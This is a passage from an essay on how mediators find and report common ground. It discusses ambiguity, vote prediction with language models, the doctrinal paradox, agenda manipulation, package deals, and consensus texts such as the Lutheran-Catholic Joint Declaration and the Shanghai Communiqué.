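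Their results only partly support this worry. The demand for an end to occupation and settlement expansion had the lowest figure, 84%, and the right of both peoples to self-determination, which leaves borders and much else open, had the highest, 96%. But the ceasefire demand was concrete and also did well. The clearest example of the problem comes from the separate dialogues, where the team listed "safety" as a shared vision. For Israeli Jews, it meant free and safe movement throughout the area, while for Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, it meant equality in rights and duties and a sense of security. The team warned that the statements under one label weren't equivalent.

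Three of the same researchers later tested whether ambiguity wins support. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, measure it by asking people to apply a text to concrete cases. If $x$ is the average share of answers that a text permits a case, the disagreement about that case is

$$4x(1-x),$$

which is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when opinion is evenly split. The average over all the cases is the text's ambiguity.

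In four Polis consultations, one about ride-hailing in Taiwan and three about climate policy in Austria, more ambiguous statements were no better at winning support from both opinion groups than clearer ones. In data from the Habermas Machine experiments, more ambiguous statements got fewer "strongly agree" ratings and more "slightly agree" and neutral ones, while the share of people who disagreed hardly changed.

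This is good evidence that vague wording doesn't always increase approval, but it doesn't rule out the problem. Language models generated the cases for these consultations and simulated the people judging them. In the one comparison with human judges, on 20 university speech policies, the simulated and human rankings had a correlation of only 0.48. A statement can also be bland without being ambiguous. "The council should keep the high street clean" is clear, and both sides would approve it because it has nothing to do with their dispute. Counting "slightly agree" as approval also hides some of the enthusiasm that an ambiguous statement loses.

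People who see only an approval score can learn to write vaguely. In Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues' *Agora* (2026), 44 students drafted policies on the minimum wage and on hiring foreign workers, with a $50 bonus for those whose drafts won the most support. A language model predicted that support from interviews with 90 people. Students were randomly assigned to two groups. One group could hear the interviewees' reasons, and the other saw only how the predicted support changed. Both groups reached about 70–75% predicted support. One student who saw only the numbers described "adding more and more words that kind of mask the meaning".

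### What a claim commits people to

Ravi and colleagues scored specificity separately from support, on a scale from 0 to 3. A draft with no clear stance got 0, a general direction got 1, one definite term such as a wage level got 2, and several connected terms got 3. They also scored whether a draft gave reasons and acknowledged opposing views. The students who heard the reasons wrote somewhat better drafts overall, but the only clear difference was in acknowledging other views. Their drafts were almost as specific as the other students' (1.68 against 1.57), so hearing people's reasons doesn't by itself make drafts much more specific.

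A mediator does better to keep the two scores apart than to combine them, because in a combined score enough approval can make up for saying nothing. One simple rule is to set a minimum for the lowest group approval and then prefer the most specific claims that pass. If 75% of residents and 90% of shopkeepers accept "shops need van access before opening time", the mediator can ask again about "vans may enter from six to nine on weekdays". If the shopkeepers' approval drops to 55%, the new claim still bridges the two groups, and it tells the council much more about what to do. The drop also shows how many shopkeepers had been imagining different hours. (Even definite claims that pass one by one may not fit together.)

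The mediator also needs to know whether the two sides interpret a claim the same way. To test "Any closure must be fair to the shops", the mediator can ask both sides whether it permits a particular closure, such as one with a year's notice but no compensation. Suppose that 90% of residents think it does and 10% of shopkeepers agree. With equal numbers from each side, $x$ is 0.5 and the disagreement is 1. But the disagreement would also be 1 if each side were evenly split. In the first case the two sides have approved different claims, while in the second the claim's meaning is unclear even within each side. To tell these cases apart, the mediator has to calculate the figures for each side separately.

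Asking a language model how ambiguous a text seems is a poor substitute for testing the text on specific cases. Dong and colleagues wrote some policies that sounded vague but that both sides would apply in the same way, and others that sounded precise but contained a disputed term. Models that rated the policies' ambiguity directly ranked them in nearly the reverse of the correct order. The researchers designed the policies to mislead direct ratings, but disputed terms that sound precise are also common in politics.

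The peacebuilders learned through discussion that people read one statement in two ways, which an approval score would not have revealed. Israeli Jews had named "the justification for the attack on October 7" as something they would not accept from the other side. When a small group of Israelis and Palestinians reviewed this, some worried that it would also forbid any explanation of why the attack happened. They agreed that justifying the attack meant claiming it was morally right, that explaining it meant analysing what caused it, and that only justifying it was off limits.

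### Votes that people have not cast

In a large consultation nobody can vote on every claim, so software often estimates the missing votes, and the way it does this can create apparent agreement. Hafid and colleagues followed earlier work in counting a person as approving an opinion if the estimated probability of approval was at least 0.5. If each of 20 shopkeepers has a 51% chance of approving a claim, this method reports unanimous approval, although we would expect only about ten of them to vote for it. The team's main findings also held on a British dataset with no missing votes, but this supports the comparison of methods more than the approval figure for any one claim.

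Predictions from interviews have a similar weakness. Ravi and colleagues compared their model's predictions with the votes the interviewees had cast on two policies, and found them 82% accurate. If the errors were equally likely in both directions, claim A's approvals of 95% and 10% would be predicted as 79% and 24%, and claim B's 70% and 65% as 63% and 60%. Claim B would still rank above claim A, but claim A would look much less divisive than it is. The 82% was also measured only on the two original policies, not on the many revised drafts whose support the students were trying to raise.

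Letting people correct the predictions helps. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026) showed participants where the model had placed them and gave them a button to dispute the placement. The display also included recordings of other participants. In an experiment with 181 people, those who explored it found the process more legitimate, even though the decisions had gone against them. But people can trust a process whose predictions are wrong, so the predictions still need to be checked.

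Models are much less reliable when they have to simulate a whole discussion. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) recreated a 2017 South Korean deliberative poll on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. Each model played 498 people, based on real survey answers. Among the real participants who took a side, 57% favoured resuming at the start and about 59% at the end. Initial support in the simulated panels ranged from 29% to 89%, depending on the model, and after three rounds of debate every panel had a majority against resuming.

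Simulated groups may also agree too readily. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) gave language models the starting answers of people in 100 groups that had discussed a logic puzzle. The simulated groups reached full agreement far more often than the human ones, by 34 to 44 percentage points in two follow-up analyses. This could be partly because about a fifth of the people never posted anything, whereas the models almost always did, but the gap remained when Shao compared only groups with similar participation. The size of the gap may not carry over to a dispute over a street, which, unlike a logic puzzle, may not have a right answer. Overstated agreement is still dangerous for a mediator, who could mistake it for real consensus.

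Predictions are safest for choosing which claims to ask people about. In the peacebuilder dialogues, estimated votes helped narrow down the answers, but the published approval figures came from participants' own votes on the final ten statements.

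## When agreement on the parts does not add up

Claims that pass their votes one at a time can still add up to a proposal that most people reject. Suppose everyone in the town agrees that the high street should close to cars if, and only if, three conditions hold: the street is dangerous now, closing it would make it safer, and the shops can bear the loss. A hundred people then answer like this:

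| People | Dangerous now? | Safer if closed? | Shops can bear the loss? | Close the street? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 20 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| 20 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 40 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Total "yes" | 80 | 80 | 80 | 40 |

Each condition has 80% support, but only 40% of the town accepts all three, because a different fifth rejects each one. Counting residents and shopkeepers separately doesn't solve this. If both groups divide in these proportions, all three conditions are bridging claims with 80% approval on each side, but 60% of each side still oppose the closure.

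A mediator who has kept the individual ballots can simply count the people who accept everything. The totals alone give only a range. If $k$ conditions each have the support of a share $p$ of the voters, the share who accept all of them is at most $p$, and at least

$$1 - k(1 - p),$$

or zero if this is negative. For three conditions at 80%, the range runs from 40% to 80%. For five conditions at 80%, it starts at zero, so there may be nobody in the town who accepts all five.

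### Deciding by premises or by conclusion

Legal scholars noticed this problem in courts with several judges, and it became known as the doctrinal paradox. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, give the example of a defendant who is liable if there was a valid contract and he broke it. One of the three judges accepts both points. Another thinks the contract was valid but the defendant kept to it, and the third thinks the defendant did what the contract forbade but it was never valid. Two of the three judges therefore accept each point, but only one finds the defendant liable.

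The defendant loses under a premise-based procedure, in which the court votes on the two points and draws the conclusion from the results. He wins under a conclusion-based procedure, in which the court counts the judges' individual verdicts.

The two procedures can disagree even when the voters are unanimous about the outcome. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three employees who own their company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They will do it if the danger is serious, the guard works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee doubts a different condition, so every condition passes two to one. The premise-based procedure then commits them to a sacrifice that all three oppose.

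Premise-based voting still has an advantage, because it gives the group reasons for its decision. A court owes the losing side an explanation, and a group that makes a series of related decisions needs them to be consistent. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. By September, those two votes limit what it can consistently say about the rest of its spending. Conclusion-based voting gives the group the outcome most members want, but no shared reasons for it. However, it gives members who care about the outcome no motive to lie, whereas under the premise-based procedure, either of the two employees who think the danger is serious could save the pay rise by denying it.

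A mediator can end up using the premise-based procedure without choosing it. This happens if the mediator gives the council a list of agreed conditions and lets the council infer what the town wants.

### Why a better voting rule doesn't solve the problem

Majority voting is not to blame for the paradox. List and Pettit proved that every rule of a very broad class has the same problem. A rule, in their sense, takes each person's answers to a set of connected questions and returns the group's answers. They ask it to meet three conditions:

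- Universal domain: the rule works for every possible combination of personal answers, as long as each person's own answers are rational.
- Anonymity: the rule treats people alike, so the result stays the same if two people swap answers.
- Systematicity: the rule treats claims alike, so if exactly the same people accept two claims, the group accepts both or neither.

Here, a set of answers is rational if it includes every claim or its negation (complete), never includes both (consistent), and includes every claim on the list that follows from the others in the set (deductively closed). The theorem applies when the group has at least two people and the list includes two separate claims, the claim that both are true, and the negation of that claim. In that case, no rule can meet all three of the conditions on rules and always give the group rational answers.

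The three judges show why. Two of them accept "the contract was valid", two accept "he did what it forbade", and two accept "these are not both true". Under anonymity and systematicity, claims with the same number of supporters get the same answer, so the court must accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it rejects all three, completeness forces it to accept that the first two are both true, so it must accept two claims it has rejected.

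Any group that wants a decision therefore has to give something up. Premise-based voting gives up systematicity, because it counts votes on some claims and ignores votes on another. A group could also let one person settle any contradictions, which gives up anonymity. Or its members may happen to line up from left to right, with all the supporters of each claim on one side of all its opponents. If their number is odd, majority voting gives the middle person's answers, which are consistent because one person holds them all. Members line up this way in disputes that suit a single statement, such as the one about how many hours a day to close the street.

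Another way to avoid contradictions is to require a larger majority. With $k$ claims on the list, a threshold of more than $(k-1)/k$ is enough. The high street example has four claims, counting the closure itself, so each needs more than 75%. The three conditions pass with 80%. The closure has 40% for it and 60% against, so the group gives no answer on it. This gives up completeness, as does a mediator's list of shared claims, which is why such a list can be consistent. But readers who see three conditions at 80% and know the town's rule for closing the street may wrongly conclude that most people want it closed.

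### Whoever chooses the premises can choose the outcome

List and Pettit point out that nothing about a claim marks it as a premise. A resident may start from the danger and conclude that the street should close. A shopkeeper who is sure that closing it would be wrong may reason backwards and conclude that the danger can't be that serious. If the group decides by premises, somebody has to choose between these starting points.

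Dietrich (2016), in *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation*, shows how much power this gives to whoever sets the questions. The board of a central bank votes on whether prices will rise. The chair wants the answer to be yes and knows that most members think otherwise, so he removes that question and asks two others:

| Question | First member | Second member | Third member | Result of the vote |
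|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will prices rise? (removed) | Yes | No | No | No, by 2 to 1 |
| Will the economy grow? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, by 2 to 1 |
| If it grows, will prices rise? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, by 2 to 1 |

The board has now accepted that the economy will grow and that growth will raise prices, which commits it to the view that prices will rise. Everyone answered honestly, and both new questions were relevant. A mediator, or a language model that extracts sub-claims, can produce the same reversal by accident.

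Dietrich asked which rules avoid this problem. Two conditions are central. The group's answer on a claim must depend only on people's answers to that claim, and the group must accept anything that everyone's answers imply, even if it wasn't on the list. For almost every list of questions, the only rule that meets both conditions is to copy the answers of one fixed person. The exceptions are lists with at most two questions and lists in which each claim implies the next, such as "takings will fall by at most 5%", "by at most 10%" and "by at most 15%". A mediator can safely put a series of thresholds like that to majority votes, but most disputes contain more than one such series.

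### Agreement for different reasons

The paradox also works in reverse, when a majority rejects each reason but everyone accepts the conclusion. Suppose all 100 people want to close the high street on Sunday mornings. Forty want children to be able to cycle there, 35 want room for a market, and 25 want quiet during the church service. If each person cares only about their own reason, a majority will vote against each reason, even though everyone supports the proposal. A mediator who maps the arguments and tests each reason will find no common ground.

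The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks that agreements like this hold much of the law together. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994), he calls them incompletely theorized agreements. People agree on a result, and perhaps on a modest reason for it, without agreeing on the underlying principles. For example, people can vote for the same law protecting endangered species, some because they think people have duties to nature, others because the species keep ecosystems stable, and others because an obscure plant might yield a medicine.

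A good example is the US commission that wrote guidelines for criminal sentences. Some people urged its seven members to rank crimes by how much punishment they deserve, but the members ranked them differently. Others urged them to choose the sentences that would best deter crime, but nobody had the evidence to link small changes in punishment to changes in crime. So the commission dropped both theories, started from the average sentences that judges had given in the past, and gave modest reasons where it departed from them.

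The philosopher John Rawls had described a related idea, overlapping consensus, in which people with different religions and moral philosophies support the same political principles, each for their own reasons. According to Sunstein, Rawls was more interested in agreement on abstract principles among people who disagree about particular cases, while Sunstein himself looks for agreement on cases despite disagreement about principles. Bales and Gabriel (2026), in *Artificial Minds, Human Disagreement*, apply the idea to a dispute that evidence may not settle soon. They argue that people could agree on certain policies for AI systems while still disagreeing about whether any of them are conscious.

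Sunstein argues for leaving the deeper reasons unstated partly because judges have little time and large theories often contain errors. He also thinks it shows respect, because nobody has to attack another person's deepest beliefs to decide a case. And it makes defeat easier to accept. The losers, he writes, "lose a decision, but not the world", because the court hasn't rejected their whole outlook and they may win next time.

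### An agreement that the parts would have blocked

It seemed that economists could settle the dispute between Stern and Nordhaus over discount rates only by agreeing on the parts of the rate. Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Discounting Disentangled* by surveying 627 potential experts who had published on the subject, of whom 185 gave figures. They asked the experts to imagine advising an international organisation on public projects with effects over more than a hundred years. They then asked for the parts of the standard formula, $r = \rho + \alpha g$, and separately for the discount rate itself, along with the lowest and highest rates each expert would be comfortable recommending.

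The experts disagreed about every term in the formula. Their values for $\rho$, the discount on later people's welfare, ranged from 0 to 8%, those for $\alpha$ from 0 to 5, and their growth forecasts from −2% to 5% a year. The rates they recommended ranged from 0 to 10%. But 77% of them could accept a rate of 2%, more than any other rate. By comparison, 58% could accept Stern's 1.4%, and 31% could accept Nordhaus's 4.5%.

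Drupp and colleagues also report that 92% of the experts would accept some rate between 1% and 3%. This is weaker agreement, since it counts both an expert who would accept only 1% and one who would accept only 3%. The question about acceptable ranges did more to reveal the agreement than the one about preferred rates. With only the preferred rates, the experts would have appeared to still disagree.

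Experts' answers about the parts are a poor predictor of the discount rate they recommend. When Drupp and colleagues calculated a rate from each expert's own three answers, the median was 3%, while the median rate that the experts recommended directly was 2%. The two figures matched for only 36 people. The difference matters over long periods, because £100 of damage a hundred years from now counts as about £14 today at 2%, but only about £5 at 3%. The result also depends on how the answers are combined. The median answers to the three questions give $0.5 + 1 \times 1.6 = 2.1\%$, while the averages give $1.1 + 1.35 \times 1.7 \approx 3.4\%$.

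This can be rational, since many of the experts explained that the formula leaves things out. Some of these, such as the increasing scarcity of nature and uncertainty about growth, were reasons to choose a rate below the one the formula gives, while the return governments could earn on other investments was a reason to choose a higher one. A mediator who insisted on settling $\rho$ first would have started an argument about ethics among people most of whom could have signed the same recommendation. The mediator would then have put the result into a formula that many of them reject.

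Philosophers seem to agree on the 2% figure too. Nesje, Drupp and Freeman (2023), in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, found strong support for it among philosophers who work on discounting, though only 29 took part, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Philosophers agree with economists on climate action*. The researchers warn that the agreement "hides important differences" over how climate policy should account for what people owe to later generations.

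### When to ask for the reasons anyway

Those differences start to matter when someone has to revise the figure. Suppose two economists both recommend 2% and both expect growth of 2%. One gives later people's welfare full weight and sets $\rho = 0$ and $\alpha = 1$. The other sets $\rho = 1\%$ and $\alpha = 0.5$. If both lower their growth forecast to 1% and change nothing else, the first economist's rate falls to 1% and the second's to 1.5%. They then value £100 of damage a century away at £37 and £23.

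The Sunday closure has the same weakness. When a stallholder asks to bring a van in at ten, the people who wanted a market will say yes and those who wanted a safe place for children to cycle will say no. If the council can foresee the request, it should ask people before the vote whether they would still want the closure with vans allowed, even though this might reduce support. It doesn't need to ask why they want the closure.

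Sunstein says it is right to challenge people's deeper commitments when they rest on a demonstrable error of fact or logic, when they deny the basic dignity of other people, or when a real problem can't be solved otherwise. He also admits that an agreement without theory may be a bad one. The sentencing commission's averages may have carried forward the ignorance or prejudice of earlier judges, and people who agree not to discuss reasons are unlikely to find that out.

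A mediator can limit the risk by first asking for reasons in private. If a shopkeeper supports the Sunday closure because he wrongly believes the council will pay him for lost trade, the mediator has to correct him, even if the agreement then fails. If he supports it because he goes to church, the mediator doesn't need to add that reason to the list the cyclists vote on.

### Packages

In the Sunday example, people accept one proposal for different reasons. People can also accept a package, a set of clauses that they accept or reject together, while disagreeing about every clause in it.

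Cavatorta and Rago (2026), in *Argumentation for Common Ground*, describe an imaginary Israeli and an imaginary Palestinian who consider two clauses. One would freeze settlement building in the West Bank, and the other would have the Palestinians officially recognise Israel. The Israeli wants recognition but opposes the freeze, and the Palestinian has the opposite preferences. If they vote on each clause separately, neither clause is accepted by both. But both people rank an agreement containing the two clauses second out of the four possible combinations, above the status quo.

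The paper represents each citizen's reasoning as a three-layer graph of support and attack. The bottom layer contains the citizen's reasons, which strengthen or weaken their position on each clause. The middle layer contains the clauses, and the top layer contains the four possible agreements. A clause that the citizen wants supports every agreement that includes it and attacks every agreement that leaves it out. A clause that the citizen opposes does the reverse.

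Some made-up strengths show how this produces the ranking. Let the Israeli want recognition with a strength of 0.8 and oppose the freeze with 0.5, and let the Palestinian want the freeze with 0.7 and oppose recognition with 0.4. Adding the supports and subtracting the attacks gives these totals:

| Agreement | Israeli | Palestinian | Both citizens combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither clause (status quo) | −0.8 + 0.5 = −0.3 | −0.7 + 0.4 = −0.3 | −0.6 |
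| Freeze only | −0.8 − 0.5 = −1.3 | 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 | −0.2 |
| Recognition only | 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3 | −0.7 − 0.4 = −1.1 | 0.2 |
| Both clauses | 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 | 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 | 0.6 |

Each citizen gains more from the clause they want than they lose from the clause they oppose, so both prefer the exchange to the status quo. In the paper's example, this is possible because each has a reason that weakens their own objection. If the two disagreed about every clause with equal strength, one would gain exactly as much from the package as the other lost, so the trade could not benefit both.

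The last column shows the merging step, in which Cavatorta and Rago join the two graphs at the top layer so that both citizens' clauses support or attack the same four agreements. The reasons and clauses stay separate, so a negotiator can trace any result back to the person it came from. A formula turns the totals into strengths between 0 and 1. (They rejected the formula that flattened the scores of the parliamentary debates, because under it a stronger argument doesn't always change the result.) An agreement belongs to the zone of possible agreement if its strength is above 0.5, meaning its total is above zero.

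This definition is too broad. In the paper's example, the zone includes recognition without a freeze, the Palestinian's last choice, because the Israeli likes it slightly more than the Palestinian dislikes it. Adding the preferences together also lets each side gain by exaggerating, and Cavatorta and Rago say that for now they assume people give their true opinions. A mediator would do better with the stricter alternative they mention, which accepts only agreements that improve on the status quo for both sides. In the example, only the package with both clauses passes.

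Adding up the values of clauses also assumes that each clause is worth the same whatever else is in the agreement. But negotiators often say they will accept a freeze only if recognition comes with it. Cavatorta and Rago leave such conditions to later work.

### The tests on eight clauses

The first real test used an earlier survey in which 1,152 Israelis and 1,152 Palestinians ranked possible peace agreements. The agreements combined eight clauses, including the freeze, recognition, a Palestinian state with land swaps, access to holy sites, an amnesty for prisoners and a shared capital in Jerusalem. Cavatorta and Rago gave each clause a strength based on how many people on each side preferred an agreement with it to the same agreement without it. They then compared the merged graph's ranking of 64 agreements with the share of people who had ranked each one above the status quo. The correlation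 was moderate, at 0.448.

The test of the zone itself shows very little. A majority of the two samples combined preferred 56 of the 64 agreements to the status quo. The merged graph placed 63 above the status quo, including 55 of those 56, so it wrongly accepted eight and missed one. Accepting all 64 would have let in the same eight and missed none. Cavatorta and Rago acknowledge that this was an easy target. The test also pooled the two sides, so it doesn't show that Israelis and Palestinians would each accept these agreements. And because the survey hadn't recorded anyone's reasons, the bottom layer of the graph was empty.

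For a second test, the researchers had a language model, Claude Opus 4.7, find reasons in published opinion polls, and they checked each one against its source. The model found 29 reasons in seven reports, and each reason's strength was its percentage in the poll. For example, 69% of Palestinians were satisfied with the release of prisoners, so that reason supported the amnesty with a strength of 0.69. Access to holy sites, the only change both sides endorsed, appeared in the most agreements in the zone, and recognition appeared in the fewest. This result mainly confirms that the software works as designed, because a clause with stronger combined support will almost automatically appear in more of the agreements that pass. The two-clause example is still the most useful part of the paper because it shows what a vote on separate clauses can miss.

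### Putting the whole to a vote

The practical rule is to vote on the whole as well as the parts, and to count both votes separately for each side. In the high street dispute, the results might look like this:

| Proposal | Residents who accept it | Shopkeepers who accept it |
|---|---|---|
| Close the high street to cars | 90% | 15% |
| The residents pay for the new car park | 20% | 95% |
| Both together | 65% | 60% |

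Neither clause bridges the two groups, but the package does. A mediator who settled the car park bill separately would miss this trade.

Voting on every possible package is impractical because each new clause doubles the number. Five clauses make 32 packages and eight make 256. A mediator can instead ask each side which clause it wants most and what it would concede to get it, then put a few of the resulting packages to a vote against the status quo. This works unless a clause involves a value that people refuse to trade.

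If the parts pass but the whole fails, the mediator can use the individual ballots to see who objects to what, and then try to change the proposal. In the first example, the 20 people who accept everything except the loss to the shops might vote for a closure with compensation, which would raise support from 40% to 60%. If the whole passes but the parts fail, the mediator has to record the package as one item and say that the sides accept its clauses only together. Otherwise the council could close the street, leave the shops to pay for the car park, and point to a vote in which 60% of the shopkeepers said yes.

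## Writing a statement that shows what is still disputed

The mediator now has to put the bridging claims, any package, and the remaining conflict into one text. The flag, which says what is still disputed and by whom, is harder to write than the shared claims because both sides have to recognise their own positions in it. Churches, governments and courts have written such passages in different ways.

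### A shared confession with two explanations

In 1999 the Catholic Church and the Lutheran World Federation signed a Joint Declaration on the Doctrine of Justification. Justification, in Christian teaching, is how a sinful person comes into a right relationship with God. *Two Languages of Salvation* (First Things, 1999), by the Jesuit theologian Avery Dulles, summarises the old dispute, in which each church condemned the other's teaching. Martin Luther taught that God justifies people without their cooperation, by crediting Christ's merits to them, and that they receive this through faith alone. In 1547 the Catholic Council of Trent replied that people have to accept the gift freely, that it changes them inwardly, and that faith without hope, charity and good works is not enough.

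The Joint Declaration considers whether the old condemnations still apply to what the two churches teach now. It does not try to decide who had been right. Each church therefore only had to find the other's view tolerable, as Dulles puts it, without adopting it.

The text takes up seven disputed points and treats them all alike. First comes a paragraph that the churches confess together, and then each church explains the point in its own way. Paragraphs 19 to 24, which cover two of the points, show the pattern:

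| | Do people cooperate? (19–21) | Does justification change them? (22–24) |
|---|---|---|
| Both churches | Everyone depends entirely on God's grace and cannot turn to God unaided. | God forgives sin and also frees people from its power. |
| Lutherans | People can only receive justification and contribute nothing to it. Lutherans do not deny that believers are personally involved in their faith. | God declares the sinner righteous, whatever change follows. Lutherans do not deny that grace renews a Christian's life. |
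| Catholics | People cooperate by consenting, but their consent is itself an effect of grace. | Forgiveness always brings new life with it. Catholics do not deny that God's gift is independent of human cooperation. |

Theologians call this a differentiated consensus. Donna Geernaert explains in Salt+Light Media's *Joint Declaration on the Doctrine of Justification* (2024) that the churches agree on basic truths and accept their remaining differences as differences of emphasis within that agreement.

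The sentences about what a church does not deny are important because they answer accusations on that church's behalf. According to Dulles, Lutherans had often accused Catholics of treating justification as a human achievement, and Catholics had accused Lutherans of leaving out inner renewal and good works. A mediator can write the same kind of sentence. For example, "When shopkeepers oppose the closure, they do not deny that the street is dangerous" would correct something that many residents probably suspect.

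Saying that people do not deny a claim is weaker than saying they agree with it. Someone who doesn't deny a claim may accept it, doubt it or have no opinion. If the residents "do not deny that the shops may lose money", they haven't accepted any particular figure or offered to pay.

### The Vatican's reservations

The Lutheran World Federation's council approved the Joint Declaration unanimously on 16 June 1998. Nine days later the Vatican published its reply, *Responses of the Catholic Church to the Joint Declaration*, from the Pontifical Council for Promoting Christian Unity. In the first part, the Vatican welcomed a consensus in basic truths. In the second, it listed the points on which it thought the churches still disagreed.

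Its list began with the Lutheran formula that a justified person is "at the same time righteous and sinner". Even baptised people have selfish desires, which theologians call concupiscence. Lutherans count these desires as sin, but Catholics hold that baptism removes everything that is really sin. All three paragraphs on this point contain the phrase "opposition to God", and the Pontifical Council objected that Lutherans and Catholics understand it differently. The two churches had approved the same words but meant different things by them, as the peacebuilders did with "safety".

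A more surprising objection concerned a sentence in the Catholic explanation itself. At the end of paragraph 24, the drafters had written that Catholics do not deny that God's gift is independent of human cooperation. The Vatican accepted this if it meant that people cannot earn the gift by their works, but not if it meant that justification could take place without their cooperation. The drafting process may help to explain why the Vatican had to qualify the Catholic explanation. Dulles says that a small committee appointed by both sides wrote the text and that the federation then sent it to all 124 of its member churches. Rome gathered some informal reactions but did not have to consult anyone, and people took its acceptance for granted because it had been so heavily involved in the drafting.

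The Vatican also disputed the description of the remaining differences. In paragraph 40, the drafters had attributed them to language, theological elaboration and emphasis. The Pontifical Council replied that some were differences of substance and therefore not all compatible.

The method of elimination helps to show who was right. Part of the dispute seems to be about a word. Lutherans use "justification" for God's forgiveness and "sanctification" for the inner change that comes with it, while at Trent the Catholics treated the two as aspects of the same thing. But the dispute over selfish desires remains even without the word "sin", because the two sides can still disagree about whether those desires make a baptised person guilty before God and in need of forgiveness. Dulles thinks the Lutheran position implies that they do, and Catholic teaching is that they don't. Paragraph 40 therefore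 described the first difference fairly well and the second badly.

The churches saved the agreement with an Annex. As Jakob Karl Rinderknecht explains in Ecumenical Trends (2020), it leaves the Declaration unchanged and adds notes on how to read parts of it. People disagree about whether it helped. *The Lutheran-Catholic Joint Declaration on Justification by Faith* (Gros, 1999) reports on a conference where the Lutheran theologian Michael Root presented the agreement as now unambiguous on both sides. Dulles thought the Annex merely added more quotations. Nichols (2001), in *The Lutheran-Catholic Agreement on Justification*, points out that the Annex says people receive justification "by faith alone", a phrase the Declaration's drafters had carefully avoided because Trent had condemned the idea.

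The Vatican also asked how much authority the Lutheran consensus had. Dulles reports that 89 of the 124 member churches replied, with 80 in favour, five opposed and four mixed. Gros counts 81 in favour. By Dulles's count, 90% of the churches that replied were in favour, but only 65% of all members. A mediator who reports support for a text should give both percentages, since a group that hasn't answered has neither agreed nor refused.

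### The argument over differentiated consensus

Both Lutherans and Catholics attacked the Declaration. The Catholic magazine America (2000) reported that A. L. Barry, who led a conservative American Lutheran church outside the federation, dismissed it as "linguistic sleight of hand" that let Catholics sign without retreating from Trent. Nichols reports that a group of Catholics petitioned the pope against what they saw as a superficial compromise with the Lutherans. About 250 German theology teachers signed a protest, and the Lutheran theologian Eberhard Jüngel used the word "grotesque" in attacking the claim of consensus.

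Nichols objects to how the document is built. In some places its drafters state a common belief, in others they set out two positions, and in others they try for a middle course. He thinks the first kind of passage succeeds, in one case splendidly, and the third is sometimes "sheer muddle". A mediator can avoid such muddle by marking every sentence as either a shared claim or one side's view, and leaving out anything that is neither.

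Other critics thought the method itself gave up on truth. Böttigheimer, in *„Differenzierter Konsens“ und „versöhnte Verschiedenheit“* (2005), discusses Cardinal Leo Scheffczyk's charge that differentiated consensus was an artful concept that settled for shared basic intentions instead of pursuing the truth to the end. Rinderknecht reports in *Ecumenical Trends* that the Kinki Lutheran Church in Japan did not accept the Declaration because it believed the old dispute could end only if one position was true and the other false.

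Böttigheimer replies that people always speak about God in the language and concepts of their own time, so no one formula can contain the whole truth. He thinks anyone who demands complete agreement misunderstands what human beings can know. He adds that both churches must expressly affirm the basic doctrines, but on lesser ones a church need only lean towards agreement or withhold judgement.

Dulles explains why the Vatican was willing to sign by describing two "languages". The Catholics at Trent were trying to explain how salvation works, while Lutherans give an account of themselves before God. A sentence like "I am still a sinner" may therefore be right in a prayer but misleading in a textbook. *Performing the Same Score*, an essay on ecumenical theology, defends such agreements by pointing out that two cellists can play the same Bach suite very differently and still recognise that the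 other is playing it.

Cellists, however, have a printed score and can point to a wrong note. Without something similar, "we speak different languages" could excuse any contradiction. Dulles wrote that different frameworks are not a sufficient answer, and that somebody still has to show that both ways of speaking come from the same gospel and are compatible. He thought nobody had fully done that, but that signing could still be a powerful symbol. *Consensus and Difference* (2012) complains more broadly that people in dialogue between churches have seldom examined their methods critically, and calls consensus a slippery notion.

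The Declaration is strongest as an answer to the narrow question of whether the old condemnations apply to the churches' teaching. Cardinal Edward Cassidy, who signed it for the Vatican, said in Christianity Today's *Lutheran-Catholic Declaration Better Way of Dialogue says Vatican* (1999) that the churches were "not making any judgment about who was right and who was wrong". They declared only that the condemnations don't apply to their teaching as the Declaration presents it. They may not have needed to agree about selfish desires to decide that. If the drafters had listed selfish desires as an open disagreement of substance and explained why the condemnations could lapse anyway, their critics would probably have had less to complain about.

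### Separate statements and dissents

The United States and China issued the Shanghai Communiqué in February 1972 without shared explanations of their disagreements. President Nixon was visiting a government that his country did not recognise, and the two sides disagreed about Vietnam, Korea and much else. Henry Kissinger, who negotiated the text for the Americans, later wrote that the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, had rejected a conventional draft that played down these conflicts. Instead, each government stated its position in separate paragraphs. They then listed what they shared, including a wish to reduce the danger of war and a rule that neither should seek hegemony in the Asia-Pacific region.

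This format required fewer ambiguous phrases than the Joint Declaration did, because neither government had to explain how its position fitted with the other's. Readers could also always tell who held which view. But two separate statements may not address the same proposition. If the residents write about injuries and the shopkeepers write about takings, readers learn what each group cares about but not what they disagree on.

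On Taiwan, even this format needed careful wording. China said that Taiwan was one of its provinces. The Americans acknowledged that all Chinese on both sides of the Taiwan Strait held that there was one China and that Taiwan was part of it, and said that they did not challenge that position. Like the "do not deny" sentences, this wording commits the United States to less than agreement, but it also makes a claim about what other people believed. Some people in Taiwan wanted independence and had no part in writing the text, which shows that attributing a view to a group can misrepresent people who were not consulted.

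Courts have to decide a case even when the judges disagree. In many countries, judges who lose the vote can publish a dissenting opinion explaining what they would have decided and why. The dissent doesn't weaken the ruling, but later judges can draw on it. In 1896 the US Supreme Court allowed racial segregation on trains, with only Justice John Marshall Harlan dissenting. In 1954 the court unanimously ruled against segregation in public schools.

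American judges can also split a case much as a mediator does. A judge may join one part of a ruling and dissent from another, or write a concurring opinion that accepts the result for different reasons. Concurring opinions would suit the town's Sunday closure, because everyone supported it but most people rejected each reason for it.

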